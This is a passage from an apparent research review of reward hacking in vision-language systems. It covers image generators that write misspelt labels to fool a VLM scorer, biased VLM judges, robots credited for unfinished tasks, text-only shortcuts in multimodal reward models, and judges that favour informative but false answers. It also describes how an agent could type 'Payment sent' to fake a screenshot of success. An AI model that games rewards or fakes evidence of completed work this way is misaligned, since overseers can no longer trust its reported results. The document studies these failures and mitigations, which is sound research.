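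A label can be mistaken for the object it names, either when LLaVA describes the picture or when that description is compared with the prompt. LLaVA receives pictures through CLIP's image encoder. Writing in the pictures that CLIP learned from often names what they show, as on packaging or a shop sign, so the encoder can come to represent a written word much like the object itself. LLaVA may then describe six turtles that aren't there. Even if LLaVA described the picture correctly, the reward would still be wrong. "Eight turtles under the words 'six turtles'" is accurate, but its recall is high because it contains every word of the prompt "six turtles".

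Black and colleagues attribute the problem to the VLM. They call the trick a typographic attack, a term from earlier work on CLIP, although here there was no attacker and the generator learned to exploit the weakness through training. They don't report what LLaVA wrote about these pictures, so the comparison of the two texts may also have contributed to the problem.

This is a strong case under the three-condition test, with one gap. Condition 2 holds because a caption does not turn eight turtles into six. The writing emerged while training was raising the score, which supports condition 3, though the paper gives examples and no frequencies. The gap is condition 1, which requires erasing the writing and scoring the picture again, and nobody did that.

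The same kind of reward worked much better on prompts about animals doing things. Before training, the generator never produced "a dolphin riding a bike", and afterwards its pictures matched such prompts far more closely. Nearly all of them also became more like cartoons. Black and colleagues suggest that the generator's original training data may have shown animals at human activities mostly in cartoons, or that LLaVA may recognise simple drawings more easily. The cartoon style would be a way to raise the score only if the second explanation is right. To limit the damage across all their experiments, they chose by hand the last version of each model saved before its pictures began to deteriorate.

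### Adding the marks by hand

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, altered finished pictures and scored them again. Their benchmark, FRAME, has 100 pictures in each of five domains: people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. To get pictures of varying accuracy, they wrote an instruction, changed some of its details, and had DALL-E 3 draw the changed version. For example, a picture might show four flamingos in a rainforest when the original instruction asked for three in a meadow. People scored how well each picture matched the original instruction.

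The team tried eight alterations. Three added writing to the picture: the whole instruction, one keyword from it, or the words "Reference Image". The other five drew boxes around objects, added black borders, applied a beauty filter to faces, changed the brightness, or changed the gamma, which mainly affects the midtones. Eight VLM judges then scored the pictures from 0 to 5. The table shows the average scores for indoor scenes and how much they changed, in points and as a percentage.

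| Judge | Original | With the instruction written in | With boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.78 | 1.89 (+0.11, 6.2%) | 2.01 (+0.23, 13.2%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.38 | 1.53 (+0.15, 10.9%) | 1.38 (0.00, 0.4%) |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 1.64 (+0.50, 44.1%) | 2.05 (+0.91, 80.2%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.69 | 3.06 (+0.37, 13.8%) | 3.07 (+0.38, 14.1%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.95 | 3.17 (+0.22, 7.5%) | 2.92 (−0.03, −0.7%) |
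| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.11 | 2.30 (+1.19, 107.5%) | 1.42 (+0.31, 28.4%) |
| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | 3.19 | 3.73 (+0.54, 16.9%) | 3.35 (+0.16, 5.0%) |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 4.51 | 4.73 (+0.22, 4.8%) | 4.33 (−0.18, −4.1%) |

The percentages exaggerate the differences between judges, because some judges gave very low scores to begin with. LLaVA-NEXT's score rose by slightly more points than GPT-4o's, although its percentage rise was much smaller (16.9% against 44.1%). LLaVA-1.5, a successor of the model that rewarded the misspelt turtles, is badly affected on either measure. On animal pictures, the written instruction more than doubled its average score, from 0.83 to 1.74.

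Hwang and colleagues drew boxes on pictures in four domains and had models judge them. The boxes raised the average score GPT-4o gave by about half a point for people and animals and by 0.91 for indoor scenes, while the average Qwen gave fell slightly in three of the four domains.

### How much could be chance

Hwang and colleagues summarise each judge's weakness as a success rate. An alteration succeeds in a domain if it raises the judge's average score by any amount. GPT-4o-mini has the lowest rate, 64.71% (22 of 34 combinations of alteration and domain), and GPT-4o has 67.65% (23 of 34), a difference of one combination.

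If an alteration had no real effect, random variation would still raise the average about half the time. For most alterations, an increase would appear by chance even more often, because the team tried several settings and reported the most effective one. They tried each piece of writing in five places, borders in seven widths, and brightness and gamma at 16 strengths each. If the writing made no difference, the original and its five altered versions would be equally likely to have the highest average, so the best altered version would beat the original five times out of six.

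The same reasoning applied to all 34 combinations gives an expected success rate of about 82%, which is higher than either GPT-4o model reached. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since brightness factors of 1.10 and 1.11 hardly count as separate attempts. But a success rate of 65% clearly isn't evidence that alterations raise scores in general. Some alterations lower them: the words "Reference Image" reduced GPT-4o's average in all five domains, even in the best of the five positions.

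This objection doesn't undermine the result for the written instruction, which raised the average score for every judge in every domain, 40 times out of 40. If the results were independent and each had a five-in-six chance of being an increase, all 40 would be increases about once in 1,500 tries. The objection doesn't apply to the boxes, because one of the researchers drew them by hand, with no search for the best version. GPT-4o's increases for boxes are also too large to dismiss easily. Chance remains a reasonable explanation for changes of a few hundredths of a point, which make up much of the results for brightness and gamma.

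### Whether the higher score is wrong

The human scores in FRAME are of limited use as a baseline for the judges' scores, because people and judges used different scales and criteria. People scored from 1 to 5 and considered only how well the picture matched the instruction. The judges scored from 0 to 5 and combined quality, coherence and relevance in a single number. For the original animal pictures, people's average was 2.52 and GPT-4o's was 0.67, which is below the lowest score a person could give. This gap doesn't show that GPT-4o was too harsh, and a rise in its score after a picture is altered doesn't show that it became too generous.

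Comparing a judge's scores for the same picture before and after an alteration avoids the mismatch of scales, but a higher score is an error only if the alteration didn't improve the picture. This is safe to assume for the written instruction, because adding a sentence about three pianos doesn't add any pianos, and most viewers would consider the text a blemish. The assumption is less safe for brightness, because the judges' instructions mentioned quality and a gloomy photograph can look better when it is lighter. People didn't score the altered pictures, so FRAME doesn't show how many of these increases were deserved.

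A box around a small lamp in a crowded room might help a judge notice a lamp it had missed, so part of the increase in GPT-4o's scores could be a correction, although Hwang and colleagues treat boxes as misleading emphasis. If boxes do help, they should bring a judge's ranking of the pictures closer to people's ranking, rather than raising the scores of good and bad pictures alike, as misleading emphasis would. Hwang and colleagues collected the human scores for this comparison but chose not to report how well the judges agreed with them.

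### Warnings, reasoning and direct comparison

Hwang and colleagues tried two changes to the judge's instructions, using GPT-4.1-mini. One told the judge to ignore superficial or stylistic changes that didn't affect the match with the instruction. The other asked it to reason step by step before scoring.

The warning had almost no effect. The written instruction raised the average score by 0.08 points under the standard instructions and by 0.07 with the warning. Step-by-step reasoning also made little difference to black borders, which raised the average by 0.14 points under the standard instructions and by 0.13 with reasoning. The percentage increase fell further, from 10.4% to 7.4%, because the judge gave higher scores to everything when it reasoned first. With reasoning, the increase from the written instruction grew from 0.08 to 0.11 points, and boxes, which had slightly lowered the average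 under the standard instructions, raised it by 0.07.

These results are also some evidence that the original increases weren't due to chance. The team had picked the most effective settings under the standard instructions and kept them for the other two sets of instructions. If the increases had been luck, many of them should have shrunk or disappeared under the new instructions, and for the most part they didn't. This check is limited because the pictures and the judge were the same. The warning was also vague. Telling the judge to ignore any writing that the instruction didn't request might work better, but Hwang and colleagues did not try this.

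Direct comparison didn't remove the bias either. The team generated a second picture for every instruction in the same way and asked GPT-4.1-mini which was better, showing each pair in both orders. In four of the five domains, the first set won no more often than the second. After the team wrote the instruction onto the first set, it won more often than the second in all four. The two sets were about equally good, so a small bias was enough to reverse the result, but pictures of the same prompt are often that close in training too.

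### From a biased judge to a hacked one

Hwang and colleagues did not train a generator, so FRAME shows only that judges have a bias a generator could exploit. The turtle example shows a generator actually doing so. Even a large bias in a judge may never affect training, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the generator already sometimes produces.

Some of FRAME's alterations are probably less dangerous than their effect on scores suggests, because training can only reward marks that a generator already draws. Boxes had the largest effect on GPT-4o's scores, but few generators draw thin rectangles around objects unless the prompt asks for them, so training would rarely have any to reward. Letter-like shapes are common in generated pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.4 learned to raise its score with them even though it could hardly spell, and a newer generator that writes legibly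 would have less to learn.

The size of the bias matters less because GRPO rescales small differences in score. When the pictures in a group are otherwise nearly equal, even the 0.11 points that GPT-4.1 adds for the written instruction could be enough to favor the one with the instruction.

### Unrequested writing in a newer generator

Written text has appeared again in pictures from a much stronger generator, though it no longer names what the prompt asked for. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained the 32-billion-parameter FLUX.2-dev. Their reward combined a preference model, trained on about five million human votes, with two checklists filled in by a VLM, one for whether the picture contained everything in the prompt and one for whether it contained anything unwanted.

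The team then examined 205 failures of the best trained version and found two recurring hacks: photorealism when the prompt asked for another style, and garbled or unrequested text, such as meaningless strings on a napkin when the prompt mentioned no writing. The strings don't spell anything, so they can't have raised the score by naming an object. Perhaps voters preferred detailed pictures, and detailed pictures more often contain writing. The training pictures were also only 512 pixels wide, half the width of those in the final tests, so a scorer may have had trouble telling garbled writing from real writing. Both explanations are guesses, because Ban and colleagues didn't remove the text and score the pictures again. They also don't report how often the untrained model made the same mistake, so calling it a "hack" overstates the evidence for condition 3.

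The checklist for unwanted content did not prevent this, although it included a question about prominent details that the prompt did not request. It counted only for prompts that left no room for additions, about 31% of the training set, because on the others it would also have penalized harmless invention. A few strings on a napkin also may not have seemed prominent.

Ban and colleagues added a detector for each hack and used it as a veto. If z is a picture's preference score, measured from the average of the current batch, the vetoed score is

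z − v · max(z, 0),

where v is 1 if a detector finds a hack and 0 otherwise. A garbled picture with a score of 1.5 drops to 0, and one with −0.5 stays there. Clean pictures gain nothing extra, so the generator can't earn reward just by satisfying the detector.

The veto can fail because it sets a garbled picture's score to the average of the whole batch, while the update compares pictures from the same prompt. If the clean pictures for a difficult prompt all score −1 and the garbled one drops from 0.5 to the batch average of 0, the garbled picture still has the highest score in its group. Unless the checklists lower its score, training will make the model more likely to produce it.

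Ban and colleagues compared the veto with the simpler method of adding the detector's verdict to the reward. They measured how often a VLM judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, preferred the trained generator's pictures to the untrained one's.

| Use of the detectors | Their own preference model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.642 | 0.581 |
| Added to the reward | 0.526 | 0.419 |
| Veto | 0.635 | 0.571 |

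The veto did much better than adding the verdict, but no better than leaving the detectors out. It seems to have changed what the generator was good at, since clean text accounted for 9% of its wins with the veto and 3% without. This is indirect evidence of fewer garbled strings, because Ban and colleagues don't report a count before and after. All their results also come from a single random seed. They saw no clear hacking when they trained a second generator, Ideogram 4, with an added reward for correct lettering. That reward skipped prompts that requested no text, so it wouldn't have penalised writing that appeared in those images, such as words on a napkin.

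### Robots scored from camera video

A VLM can also reward a robot based on camera video. The robot can't draw on the picture, but its movements change what the camera sees, as with the hand that only seemed to hold an object. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms this way. At the end of each attempt, the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B assessed the video and gave a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

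In one task, a robot had to pick up a nut and fit it onto a peg. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task in any of five runs. The VLM often labeled the attempt a success as soon as the robot had picked up the nut. This case is simpler than the robot hand's trick because the video clearly showed that the nut was not on the peg. It may not be hacking by Laidlaw's definition, since a success rate of zero cannot fall. It does meet the three-condition test, because the VLM rewarded unfinished attempts and training made those attempts more common.

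Gumbsch and colleagues reduced these errors by rewriting the VLM's instructions before training began. They took three demonstrations of each task and cut each one off at every possible point, which gave them many clips of unfinished attempts. A second VLM then proposed new wordings, and the method kept those that improved

(share of failures recognised) + 0.01 × (share of successes recognised).

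Because the weight is small, a false success lowers the score much more than a missed one. In a can-moving task, the original instructions led the VLM to report success in 26.1% of the unfinished clips. The new instructions reduced this to zero, but the share of real successes that the VLM recognised fell from 100% to 68.8%. The new instructions score 1.007 under the formula, barely more than the 1.000 for instructions that make the VLM always report failure. A search that reached such always-failure instructions rarely went on to find better ones, so Gumbsch and colleagues ran the search several times and kept the best result.

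The search reached zero false successes on the same clips that guided it, and those clips came from demonstrations by people or well-designed controllers, which behave less strangely than a robot in training. The better evidence is that robots trained with the new instructions succeeded more often, by up to 40% on some simulated tasks. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, success after roughly 100 attempts was about 20% higher than with the original instructions, and similar to training with a hand-written test of success.

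Some of the new instructions misdescribed the scene. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because the VLM processed it as red next to the gripper. Wording fitted so closely to one model's mistakes may stop working when the lighting or camera changes. Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge that their method could overfit to the few demonstrations, and they suggest including some from several viewpoints.

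The same problem arises when a VLM uses screenshots to score software agents that operate a computer. Text is harder to discount in a screenshot than in a picture of turtles, because a message such as "Payment sent" is often the best evidence on the screen that the task is done. An agent that can type those words into an open document could produce a similar screenshot without paying anyone. Checking the account would expose this, so where possible, it is safer to base the reward on that check than on the screenshot.

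## Reward models that learn to score answers without the image

The VLMs that gave the scores in the last section used the picture or video but misjudged it. A reward model for written answers can fail in a simpler way, by scoring the wording and hardly using the picture. If it gives higher scores to a certain kind of sentence whatever the picture shows, training can teach the policy, here a VLM that answers questions about images, to write that kind of sentence.

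### Why the loss can fall without the picture

Each training example for such a reward model has an image, a question, two answers and a label for the better answer. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, built theirs from InternVL2-8B, an open VLM with eight billion parameters. They replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. The model scores each answer separately, and training minimises the average of

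−log σ(r(v, q, a⁺) − r(v, q, a⁻)),

where v is the image, q the question, a⁺ the preferred answer, a⁻ the rejected one and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with an image added to the input.

Both answers in a pair come with the same image and question, so any part of the score that depends only on those two cancels out. The image can lower the loss only by showing that one answer fits it better than the other, and the model can do without that information if the wording already predicts the label. Suppose that in 95% of pairs the rejected answer mentions something the question didn't ask about. A model that gives each answer a 50% chance has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that follows this pattern with 95% confidence lowers the loss to about 0.20 without using the image.

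Once the model has learned the pattern, training also does less to teach it anything else. Each pair changes the scores in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer. On pairs that fit the pattern, this probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05, so they have a tenth of their original effect. Only the exceptions, one pair in twenty, still train the model strongly to use some other cue.

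### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Li and colleagues tested for such text-only shortcuts with three preference datasets. VLFeedback has about 79,000 training instructions, each with four answers rated by GPT-4V. POVID has about 16,000, and its makers produced the rejected answers by adding false statements about the image (hallucinations) to standard answers. RLHF-V has about 5,000, for which people corrected the errors in a model's answers. All three contain tasks such as describing a picture or answering a question about it. They trained a reward model on each dataset and tested it on held-out pairs from all three, where guessing would be right half the time. The training and test data had no images in common.

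| Training data | VLFeedback test | POVID test | RLHF-V test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Accuracy averaged 91.4% when the training and test pairs came from the same dataset and 68.1% on out-of-distribution data. Some transfers worked well, and the model trained on VLFeedback did slightly better on POVID's pairs than on its own. The model trained on POVID had perfect accuracy on its own test but only 47.8% on RLHF-V. Li and colleagues call that below random, but with 400 test instructions the margin of error is too wide to distinguish it from chance, which is 50%.

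The amount of training data doesn't explain much of this. When Li and colleagues cut VLFeedback to 3,000 instructions, accuracy on the other two datasets averaged 78.8%, against 79.3% with all 79,000. The control is a little weaker than it looks, because the four answers to each instruction can form up to six pairs, so 3,000 instructions may still have provided more comparisons than all of RLHF-V.

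More recent results show the same pattern. In *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), a reward model trained on 50,000 pairs from the MM-RLHF dataset scored 94.7% on that dataset's own benchmark but 51.2% on VL-RewardBench, a harder benchmark with pairs from other sources.

A drop in performance between datasets doesn't prove that a model ignores images. The new dataset may be harder, or the people and models who labelled the two datasets may have used different standards. Li and colleagues assume that all three datasets share the standard of faithful and helpful answers. They removed the images to find out what their models had learned.

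### Taking the images away

They removed the images in training, in testing, or in both, and measured accuracy on pairs from the training dataset.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | – |
| no | no | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| no | yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| yes | no | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

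A model given no images therefore did almost as well as one given all of them. This means that the wording in the datasets is enough to predict most labels, but a model trained with images could still have reached the same accuracy by using them.

The models in the last row were trained with images, and removing the images at test time lowered their accuracy by only 2.8 points. On POVID, accuracy fell from 100% to 98.8%, so the missing images can have changed the choice in only about five of 400 pairs. The VLFeedback model lost 4.6 points, so it used images somewhat more. It also transferred best to other datasets, which fits the idea that shortcuts cause the poor transfer, though three datasets are too few to establish that.

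### Shortcut-Failure Degradation

Li and colleagues tested whether reward models trained with images make the same mistakes on new data as a text-only model. They trained a text-only reward model from the same starting weights and on the same dataset, with the images removed, and used it to divide the pairs in another dataset into those it got right and those it got wrong. Their measure, Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD), is the accuracy of the model trained with images on the first group minus its accuracy on the second.

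An invented test with 100 pairs shows how it works.

| Text-only model | Pairs | Model with images is right on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Wrong | 40 | 18 | 45% |

SFD is 90 − 45 = 45 points, although overall accuracy is a fair 72%. If the model's mistakes were unrelated to the text-only model's, it would score about 72% in both rows, and its SFD would be near 0. A model that always agreed with the text-only one would score 100% and 0%, giving an SFD of 100.

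SFD ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points across the six out-of-distribution tests and averaged 39.5. Li and colleagues conclude that text-only shortcuts dominate the scores.

However, the pairs that a text-only model gets wrong may also be harder or have more wrong labels. Either would produce a positive SFD even if the two models shared no shortcut. Suppose half the pairs are easy and half are hard, and both models are right on 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones. Even if their mistakes are otherwise unrelated, SFD is 21 points, because most of the pairs the text-only model gets wrong are hard.

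In an appendix, Li and colleagues defend SFD as a measure that separates reliance on text from other weaknesses. They compare it to worst-group accuracy, an established measure of a model's accuracy on the kind of example it handles worst. The comparison doesn't answer the objection, because the worst group can be harder too. They didn't check whether the pairs were more difficult or had worse labels, for example by asking people to label them again.

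Difficulty alone can't explain the largest SFD, 57.5. Accuracy on the pairs that the text-only model got right can't exceed 100%, so accuracy on the others was at most 42.5%. If those pairs were only hard, a model should still score near 50% by guessing. Something must have pushed the model towards the wrong answers, either a shortcut or many wrong labels. The low SFDs are much weaker evidence of this, since difficulty alone could easily produce a gap of 14.2 points.

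### The trace that POVID leaves in the text

POVID is the clearest example of where a shortcut comes from. Adding a hallucination to a correct answer often adds a description that has nothing to do with the question. Suppose the question is about the colour of a man's jacket. The preferred answer might be "The jacket is blue", and the rejected one "The jacket is green, and a small dog is sitting next to him". A model can learn to mark down the dog because nobody asked about it, without checking whether there is a dog or what colour the jacket is. (This pair is invented, but Li and colleagues found the same pattern in POVID's data.)

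A small stress test used one POVID example with both answers slightly edited. Neither the text-only model nor the model with images scored the preferred answer higher. One example can't show how common this mistake is, but in this case having the image didn't prevent it.

Answer length is a more familiar shortcut. The preferred answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback's and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. A model that learned from POVID to prefer short answers would therefore choose wrongly on about two thirds of RLHF-V's pairs. This may partly explain why that transfer failed so badly.

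Length, however, explains only part of what the text-only models learned. Always choosing the longer answer would be right on about 68% of RLHF-V's pairs, but the text-only model reached 85.5%. Li and colleagues also reduced each test set until the preferred and rejected answers were equally long overall. The text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly, so they must have been using other patterns, such as POVID's irrelevant details. Li and colleagues balanced only the test pairs, so the experiment doesn't show what a reward model would learn from balanced training pairs.

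Correcting scores for length hasn't helped much either. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, divided each score by the logarithm of the answer's length during training and saw no improvement on reward-model benchmarks.

Li and colleagues also attribute the shortcuts to text being easier to learn from than a picture full of fine detail. To test this, they let their model divide each picture into more pieces, which gave it more of the detail. Models trained on POVID and RLHF-V then did somewhat better on other datasets, but increasing the limit from 6 pieces to 12 hardly reduced SFD.

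### Giving more weight to pairs where the text misleads

Removing every such pattern by hand isn't practical, because people may not notice most of them. Li and colleagues instead use a text-only model to find the pairs where the wording doesn't help. They train it alongside the main reward model on the same pairs without the images. If L is the main model's loss on a pair and Lₜ is the text-only model's loss on it, they give the pair the weight

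w = Lₜ / (L + Lₜ),

which they call the Shortcut-Failure Coefficient, and the main model minimises the average of w · L. The weight acts as a fixed number in each update, so the main model can't lower its loss by changing the weight.

If the text-only model gives the preferred answer in a pair a 95% chance and the main model gives it 80%, the losses are 0.05 and 0.22, and the weight is 0.19. In another pair, misleading wording leads the text-only model to give the preferred answer only a 10% chance, while the main model gives it 60%. The losses are then 2.30 and 0.51, and the weight is 0.82. Relative to the first pair, the second has over four times the influence it would have if the weights were equal.

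The formula also limits the damage from wrong labels. If both models give the label a very low probability, both losses are high and the weight is about one half. A simpler rule using only the text-only model's loss would give such a pair a very large weight.

Li and colleagues also justify the weight with information theory. If both models are well trained, their average losses approximate how uncertain the label is given the text alone and given both the text and the image. If the image removes a share ρ of the uncertainty that the text leaves, the weight is about 1/(2 − ρ). It rises from one half, when the image removes none of that uncertainty, to 1, when the image removes all of it. The weights for individual pairs can vary much more than this, as in the example above, because a model's loss on one pair can be far from its average.

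With this method, accuracy on out-of-distribution data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the training distribution fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller reward models with two and four billion parameters gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on out-of-distribution data. Training requires a second model, but developers can discard it afterwards, so scoring an answer takes no more compute than before.

SFD fell in all six tests. This is better evidence for shortcuts than the original SFD values, because the test pairs and labels stayed the same. If those pairs had merely been difficult or badly labelled, changing the weights in training should not have helped so much. The remaining gap between 90.2% and 78.5% could come from shortcuts the method missed or from real differences between the datasets.

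### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Li and colleagues tested whether a better reward model leads to better answers. They had InternVL2-8B write 64 answers to each question in three benchmarks. A reward model picked the answer it scored highest, and GPT-4o graded that answer. MM-Vet tests a range of visual skills, LLaVA-Bench tests helpfulness and reasoning, and MMHal-V tests for hallucinations.

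| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

The reweighted model picked better answers in all nine comparisons. In two cases, picking the answer with the highest reward from a standard model was worse than picking one at random. Selection with the POVID model lowered the LLaVA-Bench grade from 73.3 to 69.6, and selection with the RLHF-V model lowered the MM-Vet grade from 43.4 to 39.9.

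These two results look like reward hacking by Laidlaw's definition if we treat GPT-4o's grade as the true reward and if the reward model's scores correlated with those grades over the VLM's ordinary answers. Li and colleagues don't report whether the scores and grades correlated. They also didn't examine whether the selected answers shared some feature, such as being unusually short, so the three-condition test can't settle the question either.

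Li and colleagues also varied the number of answers to choose from and found that the reweighted models held up better as that number grew, which they interpret as resistance to overoptimisation. But choosing among 64 answers is mild optimisation. It can move the output distribution at most about 3.2 nats of KL divergence (ln 64 − 63/64) from the starting model, and every selected answer is one the VLM would sometimes write anyway. Reinforcement learning can go much further and make rare kinds of answer common. Li and colleagues didn't train a VLM against any of their reward models, so it is unknown whether reweighting would still help under reinforcement learning. GPT-4o is also a prompted judge that is itself biased towards certain wording.

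### Textual preferences worth keeping

Some preferences based on wording alone are sound. *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows its reward model's scores for two answers to a geometry question. Both reach the correct area, but one includes repeated checks of the same sum, interrupted by "wait". The concise answer scored 5.86 and the rambling one −15.5. Preferring the concise answer doesn't require the image, but the size of the gap is more worrying. In a Bradley–Terry model, a 21-point difference means near certainty that one answer is preferred, even though both are correct here.

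Textual preferences can also improve a model's judgement of images. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, combined a text-only reward model with a VLM without any further training. Both models descend from the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B. In one version of the method, the merged weights for the shared layers are

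θ_merged = θ_base + λ(θ_VLM − θ_base) + λ(θ_RM − θ_base),

so they contain what the VLM learned about handling images and what the reward model learned about good answers, both scaled by λ. The merged model keeps the VLM's image encoder and the reward model's output layer.

On VL-RewardBench, where guessing gets 50%, the text-only reward model was right on 38.9% of pairs, the VLM on 42.9%, and the best merged model on 59.7%. In one example, the question was what remained on a tray, and the correct answer was two portions of fries. The text-only model gave a score of 1.21 to an answer that mentioned two hot dogs and some fries, and 0.57 to the correct answer. The best merged model gave the correct answer 2.59 and the other 0.63.

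When Li, Lin and colleagues removed the images, the best merged model's accuracy fell from 59.7% to 44.5%. The textual preferences therefore helped because the model could combine them with information from the images. But on the standard questions of MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level problems, where the merged model had to pick the best of eight answers, its accuracy was 30.3% with images and 32.1% without. The researchers suggest that judging these answers depends more on whether the written reasoning is coherent.

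Training on text first can help too. In *MSRL*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that writes out its reasoning before it chooses an answer. They used 400,000 text preferences, then 20,000 examples with captions in place of images or videos, and finally 20,000 with the images or videos themselves. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 75.9%, against 66.6% for a model trained only on the same multimodal preferences. Without the text stage it was 68.8%, but that run also left out 40,000 worked examples that taught the model how to reason about preferences, which may explain part of the difference. The text stage seems to have helped most on general questions, where accuracy rose from 62.7% to 75.4%. On pairs that test for hallucination, it rose from 73.4% to 78.2%.

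Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained the same VLM separately on several preference datasets. The model trained on Olmo-2, a text-only dataset, scored 71.4% on Multimodal RewardBench, slightly more than the 69.8% for the model trained on MMPR, a much larger dataset with images. But on the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench, the models trained on text preferences scored 57.6% to 62.6%, while the MMPR model scored 95.5%. Text preferences can teach a model what a clear or well-reasoned answer looks like, but they contain no examples of checking a claim against a picture. The MMPR model still needs to be tested on these pairs without images, because its score may also depend on wording, as POVID's perfect score almost entirely did.

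Reweighting doesn't distinguish good textual judgements from shortcuts. A pair gets a low weight whether the text-only model is right because the rejected answer contradicts itself or because the model relies on one of POVID's irrelevant details. Testing the text-only model on other datasets could help separate the two, since a preference for consistent answers should transfer better than one based on a quirk of how a single dataset was made.

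Another approach gives the reward model more information about the picture in words. An early example is LLaVA-RLHF (2023), by Sun, Shen and colleagues, which *Skywork-VL Reward* credits with pioneering the use of human feedback to train VLMs. Its reward model received additional facts, such as image captions, along with the answers it had to score. A caption makes a false claim easier to catch only if it mentions the relevant detail. Li, Lin and colleagues tried a related method without training, in which the VLM described the picture and the description was passed to the text-only reward model. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose only from 38.9% to 43.8%. Adding captions to the training data wouldn't remove a shortcut like POVID's either, because if the wording of the answers already predicts the label, the loss can fall without the image or the caption.

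## Judges that prefer the more informative answer to the correct one

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, gave a VLM judge a picture of a park bench, a question asking for the park's name, and two answers. The first answer didn't name the park, while the second gave a name and claimed it was inscribed on the bench. The picture shows no name, so human annotators preferred the first answer, but the judge chose the second. When the team asked the same model the question directly, it correctly replied that the picture didn't show the name.

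The model could therefore extract enough from the picture to reject the invented name, but failed to do so as a judge. Zou and colleagues attribute this failure to a preference for informative answers, which add explanations, facts, context or examples to a minimal reply. Common judging prompts encourage this preference by listing accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and detail as criteria, since only accuracy requires checking the picture.

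### Measuring the preference

Zou and colleagues use two measures, both based on accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the answer that people preferred. The Image Reliance Score (IRS) is

IRS = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it.

For the second measure, GPT-4o reads the question and both answers without the image and decides which answer is more informative. Informativeness bias (IB) is then

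IB = accuracy where people preferred the more informative answer − accuracy where they preferred the less informative one.

On MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark with 7,756 pairs, GPT-4o's accuracy was 66.45% with the image and 65.46% without it, an IRS of 0.99 points. None of the six models tested gained more than 2.9 points from the image on this benchmark, or more than about 4 points on VL-RewardBench.

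GPT-4o's informativeness bias was 59.0 points. People preferred the less informative answer in 32% of the pairs, so its accuracy on each group follows by arithmetic. If a is its accuracy on the other 68% and b its accuracy on these, then

0.68a + 0.32b = 66.45 and a − b = 59.0,

which gives a ≈ 85.3 and b ≈ 26.3. Zou and colleagues report the same two figures. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, GPT-4o would be right about 56% of the time. The last column of the table gives this average for five judges (it is arithmetic from the second and third columns).

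| Judge | Overall accuracy | More informative answer is better | Less informative answer is better | IB | Accuracy on a balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 66.9 | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 65.3 | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 | 55.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 | 56.9 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2 | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 | 53.9 |

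Always picking the more informative answer would give 68% accuracy on the original pairs, higher than that of any judge in the table. Low bias doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Phi-4-multimodal has the lowest bias of the five judges and also the lowest accuracy on a balanced set.

### How much the image matters

A low IRS doesn't establish that judges are nearly blind to images, which is how Zou and colleagues describe them, because the score is a net figure. If the image corrects 500 decisions and makes 450 others wrong, the score reflects only the difference of 50.

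Two of their other results suggest that the image matters more than this. The IRS was higher on pairs where the less informative answer was better, and removing the image increased the informativeness bias by up to 18.6 points. These are the same result, though Zou and colleagues treat them as separate evidence. By definition, the difference in IRS between the two groups of pairs equals the change in bias when the image is removed.

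Suppose that on a benchmark with the same 68/32 split, adding the image lowers the bias by 18.6 points and raises overall accuracy by 1 point. Accuracy must then rise by nearly 14 points where the less informative answer is better and fall by about 5 where the more informative one is. Such a judge uses the image a good deal, but most of the effect doesn't show up in overall accuracy.

### Other explanations for the gap

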